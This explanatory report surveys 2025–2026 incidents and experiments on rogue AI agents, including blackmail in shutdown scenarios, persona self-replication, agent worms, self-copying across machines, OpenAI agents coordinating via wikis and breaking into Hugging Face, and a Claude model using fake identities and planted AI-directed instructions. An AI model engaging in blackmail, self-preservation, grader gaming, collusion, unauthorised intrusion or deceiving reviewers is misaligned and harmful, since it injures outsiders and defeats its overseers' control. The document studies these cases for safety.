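In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments in which models from several companies managed the email of a fictional business. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs.

The scenario put the secret and the threat of shutdown side by side and left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the 96% rate is weak evidence of how often an agent would do this in an ordinary office. It does show that the model resorted to blackmail without a human proposing it. Opus 4 also blackmailed far more often when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning than when it suspected a test. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, hardly ever behaved this way in similar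 tests, but it was also better at noticing tests, which makes the improvement hard to measure.

The MJ Rathbun case was followed by another in July 2026, when a Claude model in a UK security test used fake identities to pressure a real open-source maintainer. For an agent trying to keep running for a long time, threats are probably the worst of these methods. A paid worker or a devoted user has no reason to report the agent, but a blackmail victim can end the arrangement at any time with one email to the provider.

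## Experiments on carrying an agent to other machines and other models

After a provider closes an agent's account, the agent's files are still on the operator's machine, and somebody can connect them to another model. It is less clear how much of the old agent this restores. The *identity files* are plain text, so they can be copied exactly. Part of the *persona* comes from the model's training and may not carry over. The agent's *level of ability* depends mostly on the model, which a hosted agent can't take with it. Most experiments have tested only one of these three, so a success with one is weak evidence about the other two.

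### One set of files, nine models

The files at least work with models from more than one company. Shapira and colleagues studied agents that used the same kinds of files whether they ran on Claude or Kimi K2.5, but the researchers didn't move any single agent from one model to the other.

*Nine Models, One Soul* (Hexx, 2026) describes a much less formal attempt at this in February 2026. It is written in the voice of an agent that normally runs on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent and its human gave the same identity files to nine models and asked each one, "Do you feel like me?", and none said yes.

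This is an anonymous web page, and the question is a poor test anyway. A model may deny being somebody else because its training discourages such claims, whatever the files contain. A provider would care more about whether the copy continues the same projects, writes to the same people and breaks the same rules, which it could do even if it doesn't "feel like" the original.

### A persona that specified its own training data

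*Persona self-replication experiment*, an essay from April 2026, tests whether *fine-tuning* can move a persona more faithfully than a prompt alone. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on chosen examples. The persona came from Reddit and belongs to the same family as the spiral personas of 2025. Its prompt describes the model as "recursion seeking meaning" and says it was made to "become" rather than to serve.

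The experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 224 conversations, until it favoured the persona even without the prompt.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained fine-tuning to this model and asked it, in character, what a successor should preserve.
3. Sonnet turned the answers into a specification with 7 kinds of user, 10 topics, 10 behaviors, 16 vocabulary terms and 8 things to avoid.
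4. Sonnet then wrote the user's side of 50 new conversations to fit the specification, and the fine-tuned model wrote the persona's side.
5. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh GPT-4o on those 50 conversations and nothing else.

To measure the result, they showed each model seven descriptions of an identity it might take on, with random labels, and had it rate each one from −2 to +2. The preference score is

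preference = rating of the persona − average rating of the other six identities

The main results come from four trials per model with no persona prompt, so they reflect what the training had put into the weights.

| Model, without the persona prompt | Preference score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | −1.08 |
| GPT-4o after the researchers' 224 conversations | +0.88 |
| Fresh GPT-4o after the persona's 50 conversations (the "offspring") | +1.38 |
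| Llama-3.3-70B before fine-tuning | +0.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B after the same 50 conversations | +0.42 |

Fifty conversations were enough to raise GPT-4o's rating of the persona from −0.50 to +2.00, the top of the scale. Its average rating of the other six identities hardly changed, rising from 0.58 to 0.62.

A perfect copy would have scored +0.88 like its parent, so the offspring's higher score doesn't make it a better copy. The essay also argues that the persona's own specifications worked better than the researchers' choices. This is hard to tell because the two sets of conversations differed in size and style, and the model that wrote the persona's replies in the 50 conversations had already received the researchers' training.

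The transfer to Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, was much weaker. Llama's score rose by 0.17, against 2.46 for GPT-4o. Rating the persona one point higher in just one of the four trials would have raised Llama's score by 0.25, so the rise could easily be chance. The researchers trained Llama on replies written in GPT-4o's style, which made the transfer harder, and a more careful attempt might do better.

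### Could the original recognise its copy?

The researchers also gave the original persona two answers to each of 50 questions, one its own and one from a rival model, and asked it to pick its own. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Rival, using the same persona prompt | How often the original picked its own answer |
|---|---|
| The original model again, as a check | 52% |
| The offspring | 58% |
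| The fine-tuned Llama | 52% |
| GPT-4o with no fine-tuning | 22% |

The original showed no clear ability to tell itself from its offspring or from Llama. But with only 50 questions, a score of 58% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 72%. *Persona self-replication experiment* acknowledges that thousands of questions would probably reveal a difference.

The bottom row shows a bigger problem, because the judge mistook an ordinary GPT-4o with the same prompt for the original in 39 of 50 cases. Guessing would almost never give such a lopsided result, so the judge could evidently tell the two apart but mislabeled them. A score near 50% might therefore mean that two models are alike, or that the judge's correct and mistaken identifications cancelled out. The judge's instructions also affected the outcome. Under an earlier wording, it preferred Llama's answers to its own 74%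 of the time, and the researchers then rewrote the instructions to warn it against exaggerated versions of itself.

Most of the offspring's resemblance to the original seems to have come from the prompt. When the offspring answered without it, the original picked out its own answer 98% of the time. For a persona like this one, copying the prompt may therefore preserve more of the recognisable character than fine-tuning does. But this persona has an unusually showy style, and a plainer one might depend more on training.

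The experiment also did not show an agent escaping by itself. Researchers built the starting model and ran the training, and a second company's model did the interviewing and planning. Nobody tested whether the copies could do useful work or would do anything harmful. The successful copy was a GPT-4o model on OpenAI's servers, where OpenAI could switch it off. Only the Llama copy could have run elsewhere, and the evidence of transfer is weakest for that copy.

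The essay argues reasonably that this understates the danger, because GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones need less help. It gives three reasons why the 2025 personas faded: OpenAI controlled the weights and the hardware, OpenAI was willing to train against the personas, and other developers didn't offer them a refuge. The first reason doesn't apply at all to an open-weight model, so a determined user could keep the persona going there whatever OpenAI did, though probably less faithfully.

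### Instructions that spread between agents

An agent's text can also spread without a new account by getting into other people's agents, each of which already has a machine, a model and an operator who pays the bill.

*Here Comes the AI Worm*, by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), was an early demonstration of a message that spread between AI email assistants by leading each one to repeat it in the messages it wrote. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the test, which used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. In one configuration, about one in five messages that an affected assistant wrote compromised a new assistant. The test took place in a controlled setting, and the study reported no such worm on public email systems.

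Later experiments, from 2026, used more capable agents. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran 2,250 trials on an isolated network with unmodified OpenClaw software and five models. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials and survived restarts because it changed the agent's files. It spread through up to five agents in a row. It tended to fade when each model had to write out the attack text again, because the models reworded it. A version adapted for the Hermes scaffold succeeded about as often. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) also reports that attacks spread between different scaffolds through saved files, without human involvement.

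OpenClaw's existing sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the machine, stopped the attack completely. But none of the public configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined had the necessary controls switched on.

How many agents would need the sandbox? Suppose each affected agent meets *c* others, the attack succeeds 63% of the time on an unprotected agent, and a share *s* of all agents use the sandbox. The average number of new cases per affected agent is

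*R* = *c* × 0.63 × (1 − *s*)

The attack dies out if *R* stays below 1. That requires just over 68% of agents to use the sandbox if each agent has five contacts, or about 21% if each has two. These contact numbers are invented, and the fading would lower *R* further. Still, the calculation shows why a setting that fully protects an agent using it does little for the others when few use it.

The attacks in these experiments spread as text. The affected agents keep their own models, so the attack gains whatever abilities they already have, and it carries a persona only if somebody writes one into the message. People wrote the attacks, so the results don't show that an agent would come up with one. The affected agents use many unrelated accounts belonging to innocent customers, so a provider couldn't stop the attack by closing the account where it began, and closing all the others would punish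 those customers.

### What live agents passed on

The worm experiments measure how well a deliberate attack works. The Bau Lab study, in which agents shared chat servers, gives some idea of what agents pass on in ordinary contact.

In the most worrying case, a researcher got an agent called Ash to adopt a set of rules that the researcher could later change. Under the changed rules, Ash tried to make other agents shut down, removed people from the chat server and sent unauthorised emails. It also shared the rules with another agent without being asked. Shapira and colleagues don't report that the second agent acted on the rules, so the bad behavior may not have spread.

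When a researcher tried to get another agent to broadcast a harmful message to other agents, it worked out what the hidden instructions would do and refused to pass them on. Agents also shared information that helped their owners. Doug, which ran on Claude, taught Mira how to download research papers, and the two had to adapt the method because their machines differed. Contact between agents can spread defences as well as attacks. Doug later warned Mira that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests of both of them, and they agreed to be more careful.

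Bau Lab describes one agent, Flux, as having started through a conversation with another agent, Ash, rather than through human setup. This sounds close to one agent creating another, though Ash probably had a good deal of help, because the lab's agents seldom managed setup without people.

The study also shows how easily an agent can lose its identity files. Ash refused to delete its whole memory file when a researcher pressed it to, saying it would not "cease existing as a coherent agent". But an agent deleted the files that held its memory, character and tool settings when somebody pretended to be its owner in a new private chat. Without a backup elsewhere, an agent would have had nothing left to carry to another model.

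Shapira and colleagues count ten vulnerabilities and six safety behaviors. These counts aren't rates, because the researchers were looking for failures and stopped once they had found one. The study used six agents and didn't repeat trials, so it can show that an agent sometimes passes on planted rules, but not how often.

### How much ability a fallback model keeps

The Palisade test, reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), most directly measures what a hosted agent loses by moving. Agents had to break into a machine and install a working model there. The hosted agents installed Qwen3.5-122B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, while the open-weight agents copied themselves.

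| Model doing the copying | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (hosted) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 (hosted) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 19% | 7% |

When Opus 4.6 succeeded, it left behind a much weaker model, Qwen3.5-122B, whose copies succeeded in 9% of attempts on a second machine and 6% on a third. At these success rates, a hundred attempts by Opus 4.6 would produce 81 copies. If each copy tried once, those 81 would produce about seven more, and those seven would probably produce none. For the number of copies to hold steady at a 9% success rate, each would have to try about 11 machines.

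An open-weight agent can keep its abilities when it moves to another machine because it can copy its own model weights. In a separate run, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt, and it copied itself through a chain of machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes. They stopped it after three copies. This was a single demonstration on machines with planted weaknesses and no real defences, but it shows an agent copying itself with its abilities intact, which the hosted agents couldn't do.

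The table isn't an entirely fair comparison. Qwen3.6-27B had a smaller file to move than the hosted models, and the open-weight agents could hand the copying to a helper agent with a fresh context. Even so, Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre chip, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released two months earlier. It also did about twice as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which scored 16%. On this task, open models were only months behind, though Opus 4.6 was still well ahead.

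Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, so the test is weak evidence about work that lasts days. The simulated vending business is better evidence. In it, the open-weight GLM-5.1 finished the simulated year with about 70% as much money as Opus 4.6. The two tests suggest a moderate gap between open-weight and proprietary models in the first half of 2026. Both kinds of model have improved since, so neither test shows how wide the gap on long tasks is now.

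If open models trail hosted ones by a few months, cutting off a hosted agent gives only temporary protection, because a rogue agent just needs a model good enough for its task. For example, if hosted models first manage a task in January and open models trail by six months, cutting off a hosted agent prevents that task only until July. A better scaffold, the software around the model, can shorten the delay. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, took a small open model of a kind that earlier studies had dismissed as too weak for serious hacking, and built a scaffold that supplied the knowledge it lacked. Much of the improvement came from the scaffold, which took skilled people to design.

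Open models have some safety training too, though users can remove it. In the Palisade test, Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of the 124 first attempts, but the refusals were inconsistent.

### What it costs and who can still switch it off

Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two high-end chips, which Air and colleagues say rent for $5 to $8 an hour. Qwen3.6-27B needs one older chip at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. That is much more than the roughly $3 a day that an idle agent's wake-ups would cost on Opus 4.6, but close to the $42 a day for a busy agent doing ten discounted tasks. Several agents could also share the chip.

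The agent doesn't have to rent chips, because many companies sell access to open-weight models by the token. Such a company can still refuse the agent's requests, just as Anthropic or OpenAI can, but the agent could then try another company that sells the same model. The developer who released the weights can't recall them.

A model provider can stop an agent unless the model's weights run on a machine that the agent or its operator controls. If that machine is rented, its host can still turn it off. If the model is small enough to run on a home computer, the operator may be the only person who can stop the agent, and may want it to keep running.

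### Inference that somebody else pays for

An agent with stolen access would not have to pay to run the model. In 2024 the cloud security company Sysdig described thieves who used stolen cloud logins to run hosted models, a crime it named "LLMjacking", and estimated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day. That would pay for about 150 busy agents on Opus 4.6 at full price. The provider hosting the model could still cut the agent off, and the victim would have good reason to cancel the login once the bill arrived.

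Unsecured servers are harder to deal with because no central provider can close them. In January 2026, the security research groups SentinelLABS and Censys reported about 175,000 computers in 130 countries that exposed Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, to the internet. The number of useful machines must be much lower, because the count covers many months of scanning and a home computer with a small chatbot is of little use to an agent that needs to work for hours.

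Guan and colleagues tested what an agent could do with computing power it had stolen. In each of 15 runs, they released an AI-driven worm in an isolated network of 33 machines for seven days. On average it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network. When it took over a machine with a suitable chip, it installed its model there, and weaker machines sent their requests to that machine. It also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended.

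The researchers had given the machines common weaknesses and built the worm for this purpose, so the experiment shows what a skilled attacker could build rather than what an assistant would do if it went rogue. Experts who spoke to Live Science about the Palisade result were more worried about criminals using agents than about agents acting on their own.

Suitable targets are also scarce outside a laboratory. Air and colleagues say that few machines on the open internet have the right chips, and that finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle. An owner who looks can quite easily notice a hundred-gigabyte transfer and a chip running at full load, but many owners don't look often. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, while a copy takes an hour at most.

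## Incidents at OpenAI: the public wiki and the Hugging Face break-in

The experiments described so far tested whether an agent could spread or keep itself going. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 were not part of any such test. In each, large numbers of agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found places to leave notes for one another, and the notes outlasted the agents that wrote them. One group used an old German wiki. The other used a server inside OpenAI and went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

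### Thirteen thousand edits in a week

In May 2026 OpenAI was running agents on tasks that required them to look things up on the web. The agents could read websites, and OpenAI's controls were meant to stop them from posting, but the controls failed on some very old wikis.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives the order of events. On May 11, agents made test edits on one wiki. On May 24, they began posting lists of links on another, DSEWiki, a German site for software developers. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A moderator noticed the posts on June 2 and removed them as spam. In the week from June 16, the agents made about 13,000 edits to DSEWiki, or one every 47 seconds.

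Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports a total of 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-given names over six weeks. The number of agents may have been higher or lower, because one agent could use several names and several agents could pick the same one. About half the accounts had names that mentioned OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", according to Fortune (2026). The agents shared answers to their tasks, along with tips on cheating and getting past OpenAI's restrictions.

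On June 19 the agents noticed that a moderator was deleting their pages. They made backup copies, which they expected the moderator to reach last, and posted a notice to tell other agents where to look if a page disappeared.

Activity stopped on June 22, except for a final burst on a different topic on July 1 and 2. Willison presumes OpenAI shut the agents down. But Reuters' sources say OpenAI officials learned of the wiki only weeks before the story broke in September. If so, OpenAI did not shut the agents down in June in response to the wiki, and their run may simply have finished.

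### Memory for agents that have none

An agent in a training run usually starts with a task and an empty history, and it stops running when the task ends. It has no folder of identity files and no timer to restart it. The wiki gave these agents something like OpenClaw's memory file, except that they all shared it.

Suppose one agent spends most of its allotted time finding a figure on construction wages, posts it on the wiki and stops. An hour later, OpenAI starts a second agent on a similar task. If the second agent finds the page, it can copy the figure and spend its time on something else. The two agents never run at the same time and don't need any information about each other. Willison thinks the agents shared answers so readily because of their time limits, since an answer from the wiki could let an agent finish before its time ran out.

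The page also let agents contact each other, because an agent could ask a question there without knowing who might answer. Each agent already had a reason to use the notes, because OpenAI had given it the same sort of task. The page didn't pass a persona or a set of aims from one agent to the next. The backup pages preserved the answers but did nothing to keep any agent running, so they only slightly resemble self-preservation.

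It isn't clear how so many agents found the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have rewarded agents for using the wiki until the model learned where to find it. In that case, part of the agents' memory was in the model's weights, where a moderator couldn't delete it. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this explanation.

The weights don't seem to have left OpenAI's machines, where the agents ran. The wiki held only text. The moderator was the first person known to have noticed the posts, and members of the Nightingale Collective worked out what they were. This group of independent researchers had gone looking for stray agents after the Hugging Face attack, and they rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Within days of their report, researchers had found at least 12 more websites, with activity both before and after the dates in the report, according to Fortune (2026).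 Volunteers were still finding others when Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) appeared, so the six weeks on DSEWiki are probably only part of the agents' activity.

### A test with impossible questions

The Hugging Face incident began with ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards against hacking to measure its models' maximum ability.

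Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw exists but doesn't lead to the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up in the agents' messages to one another. An unsolved task was nearly fifty times as likely to come up as one that had been solved.

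The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

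OpenAI had given the agents no way to reach the internet or one another. But they all fetched software from the same internal server, and they discovered they could leave text on it. On July 8 an agent concluded its task was impossible and posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

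### Successors, recruiters and vetoes

The agent that started the message board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent gathered its notes and handed over the work. While it was active, the successor sent roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found 9 that had received work originating with the successor.

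Some agents also did work that could only benefit other agents. ExploitGym grades an agent after it has finished, so an agent can't watch its own grading. Several agents left small programs running that sent information about the grader to the board after the agents had stopped. Others looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and pressed them to try experiments likely to ruin their own results.

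The agents set up mailboxes and rules for holding or vetoing one another's plans, which worked unevenly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, got no reply and went ahead. On July 13, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically after one had accidentally posted as another. However, at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

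METR also noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense on their own. It suggests they could do this because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Agents running on different models might need much longer messages.

### From a shared server to Hugging Face

About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in. They got in using login credentials that users had accidentally left on the public internet and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level control of several groups of machines, according to OpenAI's technical report. They ran commands on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data.

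The dates below combine OpenAI's and METR's accounts.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left notes on the shared server and reached the internet | A team at OpenAI noticed some of this |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the server | On-call staff looked into an alert and advised that the test could continue |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the server until it crashed | OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and resumed testing |
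| July 8–10 | Started a new board and found the Hugging Face logins | OpenAI wasn't running its monitors of agents' reasoning on this test |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out |
| July 13–19 | Broke further into OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face announced the break-in; OpenAI began investigating after an alert on July 19 |
| July 20–25 | Stopped as OpenAI closed their runs | OpenAI connected the two break-ins, ended the test and locked away the research model's weights |

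Hugging Face recognised the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. It announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the break-in to its agents on July 20, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. That was nine days after the agents had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that OpenAI failed to notice for a week, which is about right counting from the lockout.

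OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the July crash didn't know how significant the message board was, although one of its teams had seen agents using a board in late May. In June, on-call staff had also linked the suspicious activity to ExploitGym. The company therefore had several chances to stop the agents before they reached anybody else, and it missed those chances even though it had access to its own servers.

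OpenAI's published timeline contains no theft of weights. The agents gained extensive control over other computers but still depended on OpenAI to run the model.

### Cheating for a score they already had

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. Submitting it would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't check whether the agents had used the intended flaw. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the grader would check this, so they spent days trying to make it look as if they had used the flaw.

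OpenAI says a main cause of the Hugging Face attack was that agents wanted to look up solutions. METR thinks they were mainly after clues about how the grader worked, since many were already sure that their tasks had no solution. METR's version fits better with the fact that the agents already had the flags. Either way, the agents broke into other people's systems to get a passing score. Many also volunteered for experiments that could crash their own runs, which an agent that mainly wanted to survive would be unlikely to do.

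Many of the agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and then added, "Yet goal solution." Another waited until a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, then treated that post as authorisation. Some agents refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and another that declined to help move private data. But METR found that, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. METR attributes this to the agents' belief that the board's research would help everyone and to their general inclination to help other agents.

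The agents' written reasoning is unusually direct evidence of motive, but the investigators could read only a small part of it themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to go through the transcripts, and some of the agents ran on the same model. METR found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that the model had lied. At least 96 transcripts also contained falsified records of what an agent had done. The falsifications that METR found were small, obvious tests. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated grader, and there was little sign that they wanted to fool people.

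OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. METR studied almost nothing from before July 7 or after July 13, which left out the early warnings and most of the attack on OpenAI's own systems. The outside evidence is therefore fairly strong on how the agents behaved during that week, but OpenAI is the main source on how it responded.

### The Australian health portal

In September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an OpenAI agent had "infiltrated" a public health website, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). The incident happened on June 18. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that the agent was researching public spending on medicines in an internal OpenAI exercise and the site belonged to Services Australia, a government agency.

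OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. The government did not learn of this for almost three months. On September 29, OpenAI apologised and said it should have told the government sooner (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026).

The Information reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* that the agent reached non-public data. Hall describes the data as health care records in *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*. Smalley and Greig say more precisely that the agents got into a portal containing private information but didn't access individuals' medical records.

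These accounts describe break-ins and include little about persistence. The Australian breach is still useful because the agent's task was research. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something, so it is less surprising that they hacked the wrong target. The Australian breach happened during the wiki's busiest week, but the date alone doesn't show that the same group of agents was responsible.

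### The argument over disclosure

OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, a day after making the connection. The wiki case became public on September 4, when the Nightingale Collective published its report.

That morning Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and had kept quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to investigate more widely but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. Willison quotes both the report and OpenAI's reply: "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false."

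This denies one of the accusations but doesn't address the delay. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it hadn't publicly disclosed the case. It said its disclosure practices needed to expand and that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting such behavior. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, the company didn't immediately answer when asked what it had known and why it had waited.

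The claim of resistance inside OpenAI relies on anonymous sources, and no document has confirmed or refuted it. Willison doubts that a cover-up would have made sense, since the evidence was on public websites. Staff who were already dealing with a serious break-in may instead have decided that thousands of odd posts on a forgotten wiki could wait.

OpenAI had a point about the lack of a standard. It has signed an EU code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents doesn't clearly fit either category. The lack of a standard is a weaker excuse for the Australian breach, because somebody had got into a government system and the government was an obvious party to tell.

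OpenAI published the promised rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on September 16, along with six reports of unexpected or worrying behavior from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides what to disclose.

### What lasted when the agents stopped

OpenAI erased every note on the message board when it rebuilt its server in early July. METR's first transcripts from the resumed test start on the evening of July 7, and agents were leaving notes again within about 20 hours. OpenAI says it trained the research model while the first board was in use. It also found that the more serious forms of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one of the training runs behind the model, so erasing the notes did not undo what the model had learned.

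The board also survived the loss of its most important members. Early on July 12 a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR couldn't establish. All eleven agents that METR identified as the main coordinators of the Hugging Face attack were gone by then or soon after. Activity fell steeply, but by the next day another agent had become an important coordinator and the remaining agents were making progress against OpenAI's own systems.

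The clearest case of one agent continuing another's work came on July 19. Agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server, and used them to regain administrator control. A working key is just as useful to a model with a different personality, so this didn't depend on a character carrying over, as it did in the persona experiments.

A message board can't run a model, so the board's new members came from batches of agents that OpenAI itself had started. Unlike in the growth example, the supply of new agents depended on OpenAI's test schedule, and it ended when OpenAI closed the tests and shut the models down. The cleanup took longer. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. If OpenAI had only refused the agents' next requests, anyone who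 found those accounts could still have used them.

### Why a customer's agent is different

OpenAI was both the provider and the operator in these cases, and it paid for everything. It gave some of the agents much larger reasoning budgets than its products allow, and agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the board. If a customer's agent spent days on an impossible task, it would run up a bill, which someone might notice.

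The agents also ran without protections that customers' agents normally have. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to try to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they used ChatGPT's ordinary scaffold and instructions. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, and its "could" may describe the best case. A customer can also supply different instructions, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

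A hundredfold reduction would still leave some agents misbehaving in a large enough group. If 1,200 of 20,000 agents would do something like this without protections, 12 still would with them, and it took only one agent to start the main board. But the board grew because thousands of agents with similar tasks were using the same server at the same time. Twelve agents working for unrelated customers on separate machines would have much more trouble finding one another.

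These results may also not apply to the agents customers use, because customers never had access to the research model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a better guide to commercial agents, also took part, but in much smaller numbers and with its hacking safeguards off. METR notes that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too, so the behavior isn't limited to one model.

A customer's agent can't normally add to its model's training, so it can pass on only what it writes down. The wiki is therefore a closer parallel to its situation than OpenAI's internal server. Any agent that can post to a public website can leave notes there for other people's agents. The provider can cut off an agent that reads the notes, but only the website's owner can remove them. On DSEWiki, that work fell to one moderator, who deleted pages by hand.

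## Incidents during security tests by the UK institute and Anthropic

In July 2026, the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, the UK's AISI caught agents acting against real people during a hacking test. AISI was running models made by Anthropic and OpenAI, so its position was closer to an ordinary customer's than OpenAI's was. That summer, Anthropic also found four cases in its own tests, the earliest from January 2026.

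### Three days before the alert

UK AISI measures models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two of these ranges. AISI left internet access on so the agents could download tools, and switched off the providers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' maximum capability.

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the agents had been acting against outsiders since July 25. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had not built any real-time monitoring for this test.

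Staff then went back through all the runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Claude Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

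Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one run in five, but with only 43 runs, the true rate could be from about 11% to 35%. The other five models had no incidents, but this is weak evidence that they don't misbehave, because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in 10% of its runs would have a 39% chance of no incidents in nine runs.

### Malicious code, false names and shared accounts

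Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's long attempt at a *supply-chain attack*, which means putting malicious code into software that other people will install. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 first tried the permitted methods, which failed. It then concluded that its target downloaded software from GitHub, a site where developers share code. It chose a project run by a developer unconnected to the test, without properly checking that the target used the project. It got past GitHub's sign-up checks, opened an account and submitted malicious code.

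A member of the public and a human reviewer stopped this. The member of the public suspected the code and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment, and the reviewer refused to approve it. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on somebody being alert.

The agent also created several fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer for approval. After a reviewer pointed out the problem, it called the code an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to add the malicious part again. It edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

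In the worst run of the incident, the maintainer didn't give in to the agent's pressure, but the refusal didn't stop the agent. XenoSpectrum reports that it carried on until it had used up its token allowance, an ordinary cap on usage.

The agent planted *instructions for other AI tools* where it expected coding assistants to read and follow them. This resembles the worm experiments, except that no researcher wrote the attack. In five of the eight other Mythos 5 runs, the agent also tried to steer an AI that might review its code. UK AISI lists these attempts as unsuccessful but does not credit any particular defence, so the other tools may have resisted the instructions or never read them.

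One agent left *accounts for later agents*. It posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts and materials, which later agents found and used. This activity ended when AISI stopped the runs, and GitHub then helped remove what the agents had left behind.

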